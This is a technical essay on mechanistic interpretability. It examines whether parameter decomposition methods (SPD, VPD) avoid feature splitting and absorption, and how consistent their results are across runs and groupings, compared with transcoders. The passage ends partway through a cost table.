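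APD had less success with a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions. APD had exactly four components available, so splitting could not have shown up as extra components. Small changes in the settings gave very different results, and even the best run put some weights in the wrong component.

### An induction circuit

Christensen and Smith (2025), who had contributed to SPD's code but were not part of the group that invented the method, give another example in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers, which move information between tokens, and no MLP layers. Each training sequence has 64 tokens and contains a special marker twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first marker.

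The solution, which researchers call an induction circuit, has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker, and this records that the token follows it. In the second layer, the final marker attends to this token and copies its identity. Each layer's query and key matrices together determine which tokens attend to which, and its value matrix determines what information moves.

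Christensen and Smith gave SPD 100 subcomponents for each of these six matrices. SPD used one in each of the first five and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, or 16 of the 600 in total. The subcomponents in the first five matrices were active almost entirely at the positions where the circuit needs them, although the one in the first layer's key matrix was also active on about 18 per cent of unrelated tokens.

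The value matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, and Christensen and Smith believe that this requires more than one rank. On average, about five of the 11 subcomponents were active at the token to be copied. Giving each token its own subcomponent would have used all 100 and still left some tokens without one, so SPD did not split the matrix that way. It is harder to tell whether 11 is the right number. The model's activation vectors have 16 entries, so the matrix has a rank of at most 16, but no one has worked out how many mechanisms it contains. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that this is difficult to establish even for a transformer this small.

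### A language model at four capacities

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues trained four decompositions of the four-layer language model with 67 million weights, allowing 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main run. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four decompositions had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive subcomponents.

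| Capacity | Subcomponents available | Share alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 19,456 | 33–36% |
| 1× | 38,912 | 17–18% |
| 2× | 77,824 | 8–9% |
| 4× | 155,648 | 4–5% |

Even if capacity explained the whole difference between 6,500 and 7,000, each doubling would add only about 2.5 per cent to the number of components in use. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, also an eightfold range. Almost all the latents were alive at both sizes, so the number in use grew nearly in proportion to the width.

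The number of active subcomponents per token and the reconstruction error also stayed about the same across the four VPD runs. A larger decomposition could have kept the same number of subcomponents in use while needing fewer on each token or reproducing the output more accurately. Since all three measures stayed flat, the extra capacity seems to have made almost no difference.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, across many settings. One of these models is a smaller language model trained on simple stories, for which they give no counts.

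### Two definitions of alive

The main run has the same capacity as the 1× run, but Bushnaq and colleagues report 9,972 live subcomponents in it, over 40 per cent more than in the capacity test. Here they count a subcomponent as alive if its causal importance, averaged over all tokens, is above one in a million.

The two definitions seem like they should differ in the opposite direction. Causal importance is never more than 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must have a causal importance above 0 on more than one token per million. All 9,972 should therefore meet the other definition too. The most likely explanation is that the capacity test counts a subcomponent as "active" only when its causal importance exceeds some threshold higher than 0. Bushnaq and colleagues get much better interpretability scores for subcomponents when they ignore causal importances below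 0.1. With that cut-off, a subcomponent with a causal importance of 0.05 on one token in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere would be alive by its average but never count as active. Another possibility is that the runs in the capacity test differed from the main run in some other way.

In either case, neither 7,000 nor 10,000 is a reliable estimate of how many mechanisms the model has. The evidence against splitting is that the count stays flat, which Bushnaq and colleagues show for only one of the two definitions. The other is worth checking because, if extra capacity produced weak fragments like those SPD produced when its penalty was too heavy, a strict threshold could leave them out.

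The number of alive subcomponents also varies between layers. In the main run, each of the four layers had 9,728 subcomponents available, and 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 were alive. Each layer used less than half of its capacity, which suggests that something other than capacity determines how many subcomponents VPD uses.

Only 15 subcomponents are alive in the second layer's query matrix. Each has rank one, so their sum has rank 15 at most, while a trained 768-by-768 matrix almost certainly has a much higher rank. The rest of the matrix must be in subcomponents that don't count as alive, or in the remainder Δ. Surplus subcomponents in a language model can therefore hold parts of the weights that hardly ever affect the output, whereas those in the five-feature toy model were empty.

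### Splitting that a flat count would miss

A flat count of subcomponents in use is good evidence against splitting that continues until the available subcomponents run out. It is much weaker evidence against splitting that stops at a level set by the penalties, because all four runs had room for any split that lowered VPD's loss. Even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents available as it used.

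The bracket mechanism from the previous section is an example. VPD's combined penalty favours dividing it in two, and because it has only two contexts, it cannot divide exactly into more pieces. Runs with 12,000 and 140,000 spare subcomponents could both make this split. If every mechanism in the model were split this way, the number of live subcomponents would be twice the true number at all four capacities, and the graph would still be flat.

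The number of latents that a sparse autoencoder uses can also stop growing, as it did in Dorrell's experiment with points that formed a cross. Growth stops once further division no longer lowers the loss. VPD reaches that point somewhere below 19,456 subcomponents on this language model, while the transcoders reach it beyond 32,000 latents, if at all.

Testing whether VPD has split mechanisms to a fixed extent would require a different experiment that holds capacity fixed and varies the penalties. If the number of components in use stayed stable over a wide range of penalties, it would more plausibly be a property of the network. The SPD result with too heavy a penalty shows that this number can change. The experiment could usefully start from the recommended settings and vary the frequency penalty, because that term directly rewards splitting.

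A run with too few subcomponents would also be informative. With only 3,000, VPD would have to merge some mechanisms or leave them out, and researchers could then see which ones separated as the number rose to 7,000. Some of these changes might separate unrelated circuits, while others might look more like the splitting of the base64 latents. All four published runs used more than 7,000 subcomponents.

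Still, VPD differs from transcoders in this respect. A researcher can give VPD a generous capacity and expect it to use about as many subcomponents as it would with a larger one. On the usual definition of feature splitting, this stable count supports the claim that VPD avoids it in practice, at least for this model and this range of capacities.

### Matching pieces across sizes

Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 that a wider dictionary also learns features missing from a smaller one, so the transcoders' growth is not proof of feature splitting. VPD's subcomponents could also change with capacity even though their count stays flat, because some could split while others merge or disappear.

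Bushnaq and colleagues tried to settle this by matching individual latents or subcomponents between models of different sizes. For each alive one in the first model, they counted the alive ones in the second that wrote in a similar direction, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.5. They took more than one match as evidence of splitting. In the per-layer transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57.0 per cent of alive latents had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version. In VPD at half capacity, 2.7 per cent of alive subcomponents had more than one match in VPD at four times capacity. The overall pattern was similar with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

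The gap is large, but it partly reflects how seldom VPD's subcomponents match at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD twice with different random seeds, the closest match for a write vector had an average similarity of 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The average for transcoders trained in the usual way was 0.81. Many VPD subcomponents in the capacity test may therefore have had no match in the other run, which would rule out their having two.

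In the smaller run, 2.7 per cent of subcomponents had several matches, but that figure can't be interpreted without knowing what share had at least one. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent did, then about 3 per cent of the matched subcomponents had split. If only 5 per cent did, then more than half of the matched subcomponents had several matches, and VPD would look much like the transcoder.

The transcoder also has more chances of a second match than VPD does, because its larger version has about eight times as many alive latents as its smaller one. Some unrelated features will write in similar directions, so a bigger pool should produce more double matches even without splitting. This effect could be estimated by counting double matches between two transcoders of the same size. The two VPD runs have roughly equal numbers of components alive, so a low rate of double matches for VPD is partly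 another consequence of the flat count.

The same threshold may also not suit both methods equally. Leask and colleagues needed different cut-offs for different families of sparse autoencoders, and a similarity of 0.5 could mean something different for a transcoder's decoder directions than for VPD's write vectors. The results are stable for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes the choice of threshold less worrying but doesn't solve the problem of missing matches.

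For VPD, the test uses only the write vectors of the matrices that carry each MLP layer's output back to the main activation vector. These are four of the language model's 24 decomposed matrices, so the test excludes the attention layers. Because it also ignores read vectors, it counts two subcomponents as a match if they write in the same direction, even if they respond to unrelated inputs. Such matches can occur without any splitting.

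One advantage of comparing write vectors is that it can detect a split that leaves the count flat. In the bracket example, both halves write in the same direction, u. If VPD made this split at every capacity, each half in the smaller run would match both halves in the larger one. The low figure of 2.7 per cent is therefore some evidence against widespread splitting of this kind in the four matrices, as long as enough of the subcomponents have matches.

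Researchers could look for the same kind of split within a single run, which would avoid the differences between runs. They could search for groups of alive subcomponents that write in nearly the same direction but are never needed on the same token, then check whether the inputs have something in common. Some groups would be unrelated circuits that happen to share an output, but others might be one mechanism in several contexts, like the two bracket pieces.

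The method's developers and their collaborators ran both the capacity test and the matching test, on one small language model and with only two transcoder widths. A larger model would probably have more mechanisms in superposition. Unneeded subcomponents might then interfere more with the output, which would change the balance between the penalties and the reconstruction error. The count stayed flat on four layers, which is a reason to expect something similar at larger scales, but the argument from masks does not guarantee it.

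### Component counts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and is a little under twice the size of the model that VPD decomposed. They used two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With a capacity of 768 subcomponents per matrix, they found 96 active in total.

The count of 96 describes how GPT-2 processes two sentences, so it isn't comparable with the thousands that VPD found on general text. Christensen and Smith point out that the share of a model one can explain depends on how much data one decomposes it over. They also report only one capacity, 768, which is the length of GPT-2 small's activation vectors and therefore no higher than the largest possible rank of its matrices. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the count would stay at 96 if more subcomponents were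 available.

Christensen and Smith describe a problem that could make the count too low. Two sentences use only a small part of GPT-2, which leaves many subcomponents free. Training can use the free ones to build a new, simpler route to the same output, such as a few pieces in the last layer that write "golf" directly. This decomposition would need very few subcomponents but would reveal nothing about how GPT-2 works. They often saw signs of this: one layer had more active subcomponents than it should, which let the other layers have very few.

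Their remedy was to replace only a random subset of the layers in each test and keep the original weights in the rest. A made-up shortcut in one layer then can't depend on the other layers being sparse, and may be incompatible with the original weights. They note that more varied data would also help, because a shortcut for one sentence would cause large errors on others. A low or stable count is therefore reassuring only if the subcomponents reproduce the original computation, which can't be established from the count alone.

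Among the 96, three in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of the athletes' names. One responded to "obe" (from "Kobe"), one to "Bryant" and one to "Woods". Christensen and Smith removed the corresponding directions from GPT-2's own weights, which made the model much less likely to predict the right sport but had little effect on other facts. For Kobe Bryant, removing both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions had the greatest effect. Christensen and Smith suggest that "Kobe" is strongly associated with basketball by itself, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

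It is unclear whether the two Kobe Bryant pieces are one mechanism or two. Braun and colleagues expected a single fact to correspond to a single vector in parameter space, which would make the two pieces parts of the same component. But the pieces respond to different tokens, and "Kobe" and "Bryant" can each appear without the other, so a network might reasonably store two associations.

Christensen and Smith also describe a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in parameter space that reconstruct the gradient on each input, whereas SPD's pieces reconstruct the weights. It uses a top-k rule to keep few directions active and allows each piece to have a rank above one. Like SPD, it aims to find sparsely used parts of a network's weights, but its training does not include the random masks that are supposed to penalize splitting. VPD's flat count is therefore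 weak evidence about how this method would behave with more capacity, which would need a separate test.

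## Do parameter components avoid absorption?

The capacity and matching experiments were about splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues report no absorption rate for VPD, and searches of arXiv have turned up no test of absorption on the components of any parameter decomposition, though one may be described elsewhere. For now, the case that parameter components avoid absorption has to rest on VPD's loss and on experiments designed for other purposes. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the scalability and interpretation of parameter decomposition in general as still "under evaluation".

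### What the existing measurements would miss

The flat count of live subcomponents is not evidence for or against absorption, because absorption can change when the network needs a subcomponent without changing how many there are. Suppose VPD finds one subcomponent for "starts with S" and another for "short". Both are alive whether or not the first is needed on the word "short". If specific subcomponents took over every case of the general one, the general one would die and the count would fall, so heavy absorption could make a decomposition look more compact.

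The matching test is not much better. An absorbed child piece writes the parent's direction as well as its own, so its write vector might match the parent's in another run. But if the two directions are perpendicular, their cosine similarity exceeds the 0.5 threshold only when the child vector's component along its own direction is less than about 1.7 times as long as its component along the parent's.

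In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD against their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They measured how coherent a piece is by showing a language model four examples on which it was active and one from a different piece, then asking for the odd one out. A "starts with S" piece that isn't active on "short" would still pass, because the test takes the piece's examples only from tokens on which it is active.

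They also measured how much the tokens that activate one piece overlap with those that activate another, and treated low overlap as good. Absorption would improve this score. If the general piece is active on 100 words and the "short" piece on one of them, the overlap is 1 per cent before absorption and zero after.

VPD did badly in these tests. The judge found the odd one out 37 per cent of the time on GPT-2 small, 20 per cent on Gemma and 22 per cent on Qwen, against 20 per cent for guessing. ASPD scored between 57 and 68 per cent. VPD's low scores matter here because much of the work on first-letter absorption uses Gemma 2 2B, and it is hard to look for gaps in a component that has no recognisable meaning. The comparison may be unfair to VPD, since Cao and colleagues used the same importance penalty for all three models, a twentieth of the one in the VPD paper, and Bushnaq and colleagues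 list this penalty among the settings that need the most tuning. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty during training, and report that this didn't change their conclusions.

ASPD has no obvious protection against absorption. Each of its pieces is active exactly when a latent in a jointly trained sparse dictionary fires, so if the latent fails to fire where it should, the piece is inactive there too. ASPD leaves out the mask test, which had mixed or negative effects in Cao and colleagues' experiments. It does train the dictionary with a Matryoshka loss, which reduced absorption in sparse autoencoders.

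Vigouroux and Sharkey report something that looks a little like absorption. When they decomposed a small language model for CSS, one subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. They suspect that it also encodes some information about whether the text is CSS. If the model has a general mechanism for indentation, this subcomponent may have taken over its role in CSS, or the model may simply handle CSS separately. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities because it puts anything that CSS doesn't need into a catch-all remainder, which would hide a general indentation subcomponent that was inactive in CSS.

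Their experiment with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" is weak evidence in the other direction. When they decomposed the model for both prompts together, 32 of the 77 subcomponents also appeared in the separate decompositions for each prompt. Complete absorption would have replaced these shared subcomponents with prompt-specific ones. But both prompts begin with the same word, and the model's activations on that word are identical, so some subcomponents had to be shared.

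### An absorbed decomposition that passes every mask

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Let m and g be perpendicular directions of length 1 in a layer's input (g here is a direction, not a causal importance). The parent feature is m and the child is g. The layer responds to the parent by writing u and to the child by writing w, so its weight matrix is

W = umᵀ + wgᵀ.

The child always brings the parent with it, so the layer receives only two kinds of input, m and m + g. The plain decomposition uses the two pieces in this formula. But the same matrix is also

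W = u(m − g)ᵀ + (u + w)gᵀ,

because the two terms in ugᵀ cancel. This is the absorbed decomposition. Its parent piece reads the parent minus the child, and its child piece writes both outputs, just as the latents do in an absorbed sparse autoencoder.

| Input | Layer's output | Plain parent piece | Plain child piece | Absorbed parent piece | Absorbed child piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | u | u | 0 | u | 0 |
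| m + g | u + w | u | w | 0 | u + w |

The plain decomposition needs one piece on m and two on m + g, while the absorbed one needs only one piece on either input. On each input, its other piece outputs exactly 0, so removing it or scaling it down makes no difference. The pieces also add up exactly to W. The absorbed decomposition therefore satisfies the any-combination requirement, and any importance penalty above zero favours it over the plain one.

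Suppose the parent is present on 250 of 1,000 tokens and the child on 50. The importance penalty is 300 for the plain decomposition and 250 for the absorbed one. VPD's combined penalty, which includes the frequency term, falls by about a fifth, from 1,438 to 1,157. Unlike the three-piece split in two dimensions, the absorbed decomposition has no errors under masking to offset this reduction.

The absorbed decomposition works because m and m + g are linearly independent. Each absorbed piece gives the layer's whole output for one kind of input and 0 for the other, so the decomposition is a lookup table with two entries. The any-combination requirement excludes large lookup tables, because their entries interfere with each other, but it allows a table whose entries never interfere, such as this one.

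Training could also get there gradually. For any δ between 0 and 1, the pieces u(m − δg)ᵀ and (w + δu)gᵀ add up to W. As δ rises, the parent piece writes less on child inputs, so its causal importance on those inputs can fall with little harm to the output. The loss never rises during this process, whereas the bracket mechanism had to pass through a stage with higher loss before it split.

However, the early steps reduce the loss very little. Suppose u has length 1, the importance penalty is 0.01 with an exponent of 2 (VPD's starting value), and the masks are random. On a child input, the parent piece then contributes 0.0097 to the loss at the start, 0.0089 halfway and 0 at the end. Other influences on training could easily outweigh such a weak pull.

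### Where the advantage shrinks

The cancellation in the parent piece is exact only if the ratio of the child's strength to the parent's is fixed. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) assumes the same condition in its formal model of absorption in autoencoders, where the general feature's activation is a constant multiple of the specific feature's when both occur.

Suppose instead that the child input is m + tg, where t averages 1 and has variance s². The absorbed parent piece then reads 1 − t. A sparse autoencoder's ReLU would keep the parent latent at zero when t is above 1, but a subcomponent reads its input linearly, so the piece writes a nonzero output whenever t differs from 1. The output is still exact when the piece is fully on. If a mask r scales the piece down, the error is (1 − r)(1 − t)u. The mean squared error is |u|²s²/3 under random masks and |u|²s² under the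 worst mask, which removes the piece.

With |u| = 1 and s = 0.1, these errors are 0.0033 and 0.01. VPD weights the two kinds of mask equally, so marking the parent piece as unneeded on every child input would lower the total loss once the penalty exceeded about 0.0067. For the three-piece split, the threshold was 0.234.

However, VPD's predictor sets causal importance separately for each input, so it can mark the parent piece as needed only when the cancellation is poor. On those child inputs, the absorbed decomposition needs two pieces, as the plain one does. On the rest, it needs one. If t follows a bell curve and the penalty is 0.01, about 78 per cent of child inputs would still need only one piece when s is 0.1, and about 19 per cent when s is 0.5. Variation in strength therefore reduces the benefit of absorption but doesn't make it worse than the plain decomposition.

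This should be easy for the predictor to learn. In SPD, as Bushnaq and colleagues describe it, each subcomponent's predictor is a small network whose only input is that subcomponent's own reading of the activations. For the absorbed parent piece, that reading is 1 − t. The predictor only has to mark the piece as unneeded when this value is close to zero, which has much of the effect of a latent's threshold.

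Absorption is a disadvantage when the child appears alone. On the input g, the plain decomposition needs only the child piece. The absorbed decomposition needs both pieces, because its child piece writes u + w and its parent piece has to write −u to correct it. Absorption saves one piece each time the child appears with its parent and adds one each time it appears alone, so the saving disappears if the child is alone in half of its appearances. For many related concepts, the child is alone much less often. For example, a word beginning with S never appears without its first letter.

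Interference from other features also makes absorption less favorable. Suppose unrelated features add noise with a small standard deviation η to every token's readings along each of m and g. The absorbed parent piece picks up noise from both directions. Both absorbed pieces also write u, so masks that scale them differently upset the balance between them. If u and w are perpendicular unit vectors, absorption adds the following error under random masks.

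| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Extra mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | η²/6 |
| Parent alone | 20% | η²/3 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2η²/3 |

The average extra error is 0.225η². Absorption leaves one fewer piece active on 5 per cent of tokens, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty is above 4.5η², or 0.045 when η is 0.1. For a child ten times as rare, the threshold is about 42η², or 0.42, because the noise adds nearly as much error but absorption removes an active piece on only a tenth as many tokens.

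So VPD may resist absorption by rare children, such as the word "short", much better than a sparse dictionary does. A latent's threshold blocks faint noise, so a dictionary can give a rare word its own absorbing latent with almost no penalty. The hardest case for VPD would be a common child that always accompanies its parent, in a stable ratio. These figures are for a single layer's output, but VPD measures error at the end of the network, where the noise might matter more or less.

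### Is the absorbed version simply the mechanism?

A defender of parameter decomposition could reply that nothing is wrong with the example. The absorbed pieces meet the SPD paper's definition of mechanisms at least as well as the plain ones. Both sets consist of rank-one pieces that add up to W, but the network needs fewer of the absorbed pieces. Under this definition, the network has one mechanism for the parent without the child and another for the two together. The view that a single "parent" mechanism should be active in both cases would then be a human preference of the kind the definition was meant to exclude.

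This reply is consistent, and no permitted masks can refute it. But the two decompositions predict different results when someone removes a needed piece.

| Piece removed | Input | Output, plain | Output, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | m | 0 | 0 |
| Parent | m + g | w | u + w |
| Child | m + g | u | 0 |

To stop the layer from writing u, a researcher would find the piece that writes it and remove that piece. With the plain pieces, this works on every input. With the absorbed pieces, it works when the parent is present alone but fails whenever the child is present. Removing the child piece removes the parent's output as well as the child's. VPD's training never tests either edit, because a piece with a causal importance of 1 always has a mask of 1.

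Chanin and colleagues point out that gaps in a sparse autoencoder latent are especially serious for anyone who relies on it to track something like bias or deceptive behaviour. A parameter component with the same kind of gap would be no safer to rely on.

Some edits would not reveal absorption. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write vectors of pieces specific to "numpy" and "pandas", and the model then completed each import with the other's abbreviation. Suppose two sibling pieces have both absorbed a shared parent, so one writes u + w₁ and the other u + w₂. Swapping them gives the same outputs as swapping w₁ and w₂ in the plain decomposition. The successful swap is therefore good evidence that the pieces carry the two completions, but it would have succeeded with or without absorption. A more informative test would be to remove one piece and check whether the model still predicts some abbreviation.

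The original weights also give a reason to prefer the plain decomposition. Subtracting m from a child input, m + g, changes the layer's output from u + w to w, so the parent direction, m, causes the layer to write u even when the child is present. The plain decomposition represents this correctly. The absorbed decomposition lists only the child piece as needed, and because that piece doesn't read m, the decomposition attributes an output to the child that the parent causes.

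The defender can answer that g alone never occurs in the data, and that a decomposition only has to describe the network on inputs like those it was trained on. That is a fair limit, but it weakens the claim considerably. Braun and colleagues expected one vector per fact, but in the absorbed decomposition no single component holds the response to the parent.

It is also unclear whether the absorbed description is shorter. It has fewer active pieces, but its parent piece reads two directions and its child piece writes two. If neighbouring layers handle m, g, u and w separately, describing all the connections takes six links, compared with four for the plain pieces. The plain version might score better under a loss that penalised connections as well as active pieces, but nobody has worked out how to define one.

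### A decisive test

The quickest way to settle whether VPD absorbs features in practice would be to run it on a toy model with known weights and a known feature hierarchy. The published toy models can't be used for this. In the model with 100 functions, for example, no feature implies another, so there are no parent or child features.

A researcher could test this with Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, in which one of four features is the parent of another. They could feed the data into a layer that writes a different output direction for each feature, then decompose the layer with VPD, with more than four subcomponents available. On child inputs, the subcomponent that writes the parent's output should have a causal importance near 1 if the decomposition is plain and near 0 if it is absorbed. Its read vector gives a second check, since the plain subcomponent reads m and the absorbed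 one reads m − g.

The same data with independent features would serve as a control. The parent is present on a quarter of inputs, so the child would appear without it three quarters of the time, and the calculation above predicts the plain pieces. The researcher could then vary how often the child appears without the parent, how much its strength varies, how common it is and how much other features interfere. If the illustration is right, absorption should fade as the share of the child's appearances without the parent approaches a half, and as noise increases, it should disappear first for rare children. Starting some runs from the plain pieces and others from the absorbed ones would show whether VPD tends toward one of them or stays where it starts.

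A result in a toy model would still leave open how common absorption is in language models. For that, the first-letter test could be adapted to causal importances:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations that enter a weight matrix, so that it detects a word's first letter.
2. Find the subcomponent, or small group of them, whose causal importance best predicts that letter.
3. List the words on which the probe is right but none of these subcomponents is needed.
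4. On each of those words, remove the other needed subcomponents one at a time, and see whether a single word-specific piece accounts for the model's preference for the correct letter.

In the third step, a subcomponent can be unneeded for reasons other than absorption. In ordinary text, for example, the first letter of "short" may have no bearing on the next word. The test should therefore use Chanin and colleagues' prompts, in which the model must give a word's first letter, and the decomposition's training data should include prompts like them. The subcomponent activation, VPD's local measure, would also help. An absorbed subcomponent would hardly respond to the word, because its read vector cancels on that word, whereas one that responds as strongly as usual but isn't needed has had no effect on the answer.

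Redundancy could make a decomposition appear to show absorption when it doesn't. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for one task, and that a decomposition may lose some of them because the rest are enough to reproduce the output. A model might also store the spelling of "short" separately from its general knowledge of first letters, in which case the general component should be inactive on that word. To check, one could subtract the probe's direction from the activation on "short" before it enters the matrix. If the original model can then no longer identify the first letter, it was using the general feature, and the decomposition should have treated a component that reads this feature as necessary.

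Choosing the language model is difficult. VPD's developers have decomposed one with 67 million weights, which may be too small to represent spelling reliably. Gemma 2 2B represents first letters well, but when Cao and colleagues tested VPD on one of its matrices, the pieces were no more coherent than chance. Targeted decomposition may avoid this problem, since Vigouroux and Sharkey needed only about 7 per cent of the full method's computation for CSS. The target would have to include words of every kind that begin with the letter, so that neither the general piece nor the specific ones end up in the remainder. Running transcoders on the same layers and prompts would then allow a direct comparison of how often each method leaves a gap.

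## Do different runs and groupings give the same mechanisms?

The flat count doesn't show that another run would produce the same subcomponents. Two runs that differ only in their random seed could split the same weights into different subcomponents. Even within a single run, the number of mechanisms depends on how someone groups the subcomponents.

### Comparing runs

Bushnaq and colleagues compare runs by their mean maximum cosine similarity. For each piece in one run, they find the piece in the other run that points in the most similar direction, then average these best similarities. A score of 1 means every piece has an exact counterpart. Unrelated runs score above 0 because, with many candidates, the best match will be somewhat similar by chance. For example, the best match among 1,000 random vectors with 768 entries has an average similarity of about 0.12.

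On the superposition toy models, SPD scored 1.000 against the true weights with every seed Bushnaq and colleagues used. For the language model, they trained VPD from five seeds with the main run's settings. They also trained two kinds of transcoder from five seeds each, with about 4,000 latents and an average of 16 active per token. "Local" transcoders, the usual kind, learn to reproduce each layer's output, while "end-to-end" ones learn to preserve the model's final output, as VPD does.

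| What the runs have in common | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, local | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, local | 0.61 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, end-to-end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, end-to-end | 0.35 |
| VPD subcomponents, whole | 0.28 |
| VPD read or write vectors before training | 0.13 |
| VPD subcomponents, whole, before training | 0.01 |

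VPD's vectors are far more similar than expected by chance, but their cosine similarity of 0.48 still corresponds to an angle of 61 degrees, compared with 36 degrees for the best transcoders, whose similarity is 0.81.

The two rows for whole subcomponents are on a different scale from the rest. A whole subcomponent is a matrix, UVᵀ, and the cosine similarity of two such matrices is the product of their write-vector similarity and their read-vector similarity. Matches of 0.53 on both vectors would give the whole-subcomponent score of 0.28, so that score agrees with the separate scores of 0.48 and 0.52. If a transcoder's encoders and decoders both matched at 0.81, its whole latents would score about 0.65.

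When the vectors are scored separately, a subcomponent's best match for reading and its best match for writing may be two different subcomponents. If that were common, the whole-matrix score would be far below the product of the separate scores, which is 0.25. It is slightly above 0.25, so the runs do seem to find related subcomponents that both read and write in similar ways. But if the whole-matrix score is an average that counts every subcomponent equally, at most 31 per cent could be close copies, with a match of 0.9 or better, even if all the others scored 0.

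Much of the gap between VPD and ordinary transcoders may come from the training signal. The per-layer transcoder's score falls from 0.81 to 0.44 when it is trained end-to-end instead of locally, even though it decomposes activations in both cases. Local training penalises errors in any of a layer's 768 outputs, while end-to-end training penalises only errors that affect the model's final output, so more solutions fit equally well under end-to-end training.

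Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a version of VPD with an extra penalty on errors in the hidden activations. The penalty reduced those errors only from 0.41 to 0.33. They normally leave the penalty out because a decomposition that reproduced the activations perfectly would also have to reproduce the noise from superposition. Comparing several runs trained with the penalty would show whether this more local signal makes VPD's pieces more consistent.

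A high score is not evidence against splitting. The per-layer transcoder with local training is the most consistent method in the table, yet 57 per cent of its latents had several matches at a larger width. Runs at the same width on the same data can split features the same way every time. Splitting might even raise the score, because if a dictionary has ten similar latents for base64, each base64 latent in another run has ten chances of a close match.

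### Many faithful decompositions?

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They point out that neural networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights work about equally well, which may be why training finds good solutions so easily. Decompositions could be degenerate too, with "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network, instead of one true set of mechanisms. The researchers consider consistency desirable but less important than faithfulness.

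The analogy with training is loose, because all five runs decompose the same network with the same weights. The fact that training could have produced different, equally good networks doesn't explain why one trained network should have several decompositions. For the reply to hold, many different ways of writing the same matrices as sums must score equally well on VPD's loss. This is plausible, and the plain and absorbed decompositions in the previous section are a small example. Both add up to the same matrix and pass every mask test, and both have the same importance penalty when the child is alone in half of its appearances.

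Imperfect training could also explain the low scores. If the runs ended with noticeably different losses, some probably stopped short of the best decomposition. Degeneracy would be the better explanation if they reached the same loss with different pieces. A researcher could also start a new run from one run's subcomponents and another's causal importance predictor, to see which of the two solutions training returns to.

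The number of pieces can still be meaningful when the decomposition is degenerate. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input and needs both dimensions every time. One run might split it into pieces at 0 and 90 degrees, and another into pieces at 45 and 135 degrees. Between runs, the matched vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, and the whole pieces only 0.5. But both runs find two pieces that add up to exactly the same matrix, so the count is a fact about the layer even though the directions are arbitrary.

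Labels for individual subcomponents are harder to defend. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one subcomponent as active on the word "it" and another as active on coordinating conjunctions like "and" and "or". If a second run divides the same weights differently, these descriptions may be accurate for the first run but not identify units of the network itself. The scores above are averages over all subcomponents, so they don't show whether the clearly labeled ones recur more reliably than the rest.

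Vigouroux and Sharkey expect decompositions from different seeds to converge on similar circuits if the method finds identifiable mechanisms, though they note that subcomponents may differ between seeds for several reasons. They also checked whether the result depends on the choice of target. Of the 77 subcomponents they found when targeting the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts together, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt decompositions. This is encouraging for narrow targets, but it doesn't test whether different seeds give the same mechanisms.

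### One mechanism, many subcomponents

The two-dimensional example has a larger counterpart in the toy model with 100 functions and one MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the 50 subcomponents of that model's output matrix as a single component of rank 50. If that component exactly copied a 50-dimensional input, and two runs each divided it at random into 50 perpendicular pieces, the best matches between whole pieces would average only about 0.13, even though each run's pieces would add up to the same component.

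Grouping subcomponents into components changes the mechanism count considerably. The one-layer model has 150 subcomponents but 101 components, one for each of the 100 functions and one for the output matrix. When the same 50 neurons are spread over two layers, each function has a subcomponent in each input matrix, and the rank-50 component spans both output matrices. This model has 250 subcomponents but still 101 components. Someone counting subcomponents would conclude that the second network has far more mechanisms than the first, although both compute the same functions.

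In a language model the right groups are less obvious, so researchers need a rule.

### The price of a grouping

The rule in the VPD paper comes from the idea that the best grouping gives the shortest description of what the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues treat each subcomponent as either needed or not on a given token, with a cut-off of 0.01 for its causal importance. A group counts as needed whenever any of its members is. The cost of a grouping is

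cost = s₁(log₂k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂k + αr₂) + … + s_k(log₂k + αr_k),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which the network needs group i, and rᵢ is the group's rank, which they approximate by its number of subcomponents. Picking out one group among k takes log₂k bits. The term αrᵢ stands for the length of the group's contents, and the researcher chooses α.

Merging two groups leaves fewer groups to name, but the whole merged group then has to be described even on tokens where the network needs only part of it. A larger α increases the penalty for this extra description.

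Suppose a decomposition has four subcomponents, A, B, C and D, and the network needs each of them on 100 tokens. It needs A and B together on 90 tokens, and C and D together on 50. It never needs A or B on the same token as C or D. The table gives the cost of the best grouping of each size, with the lowest cost for each α in bold.

| Grouping | Components | α = 0.25 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 20 |
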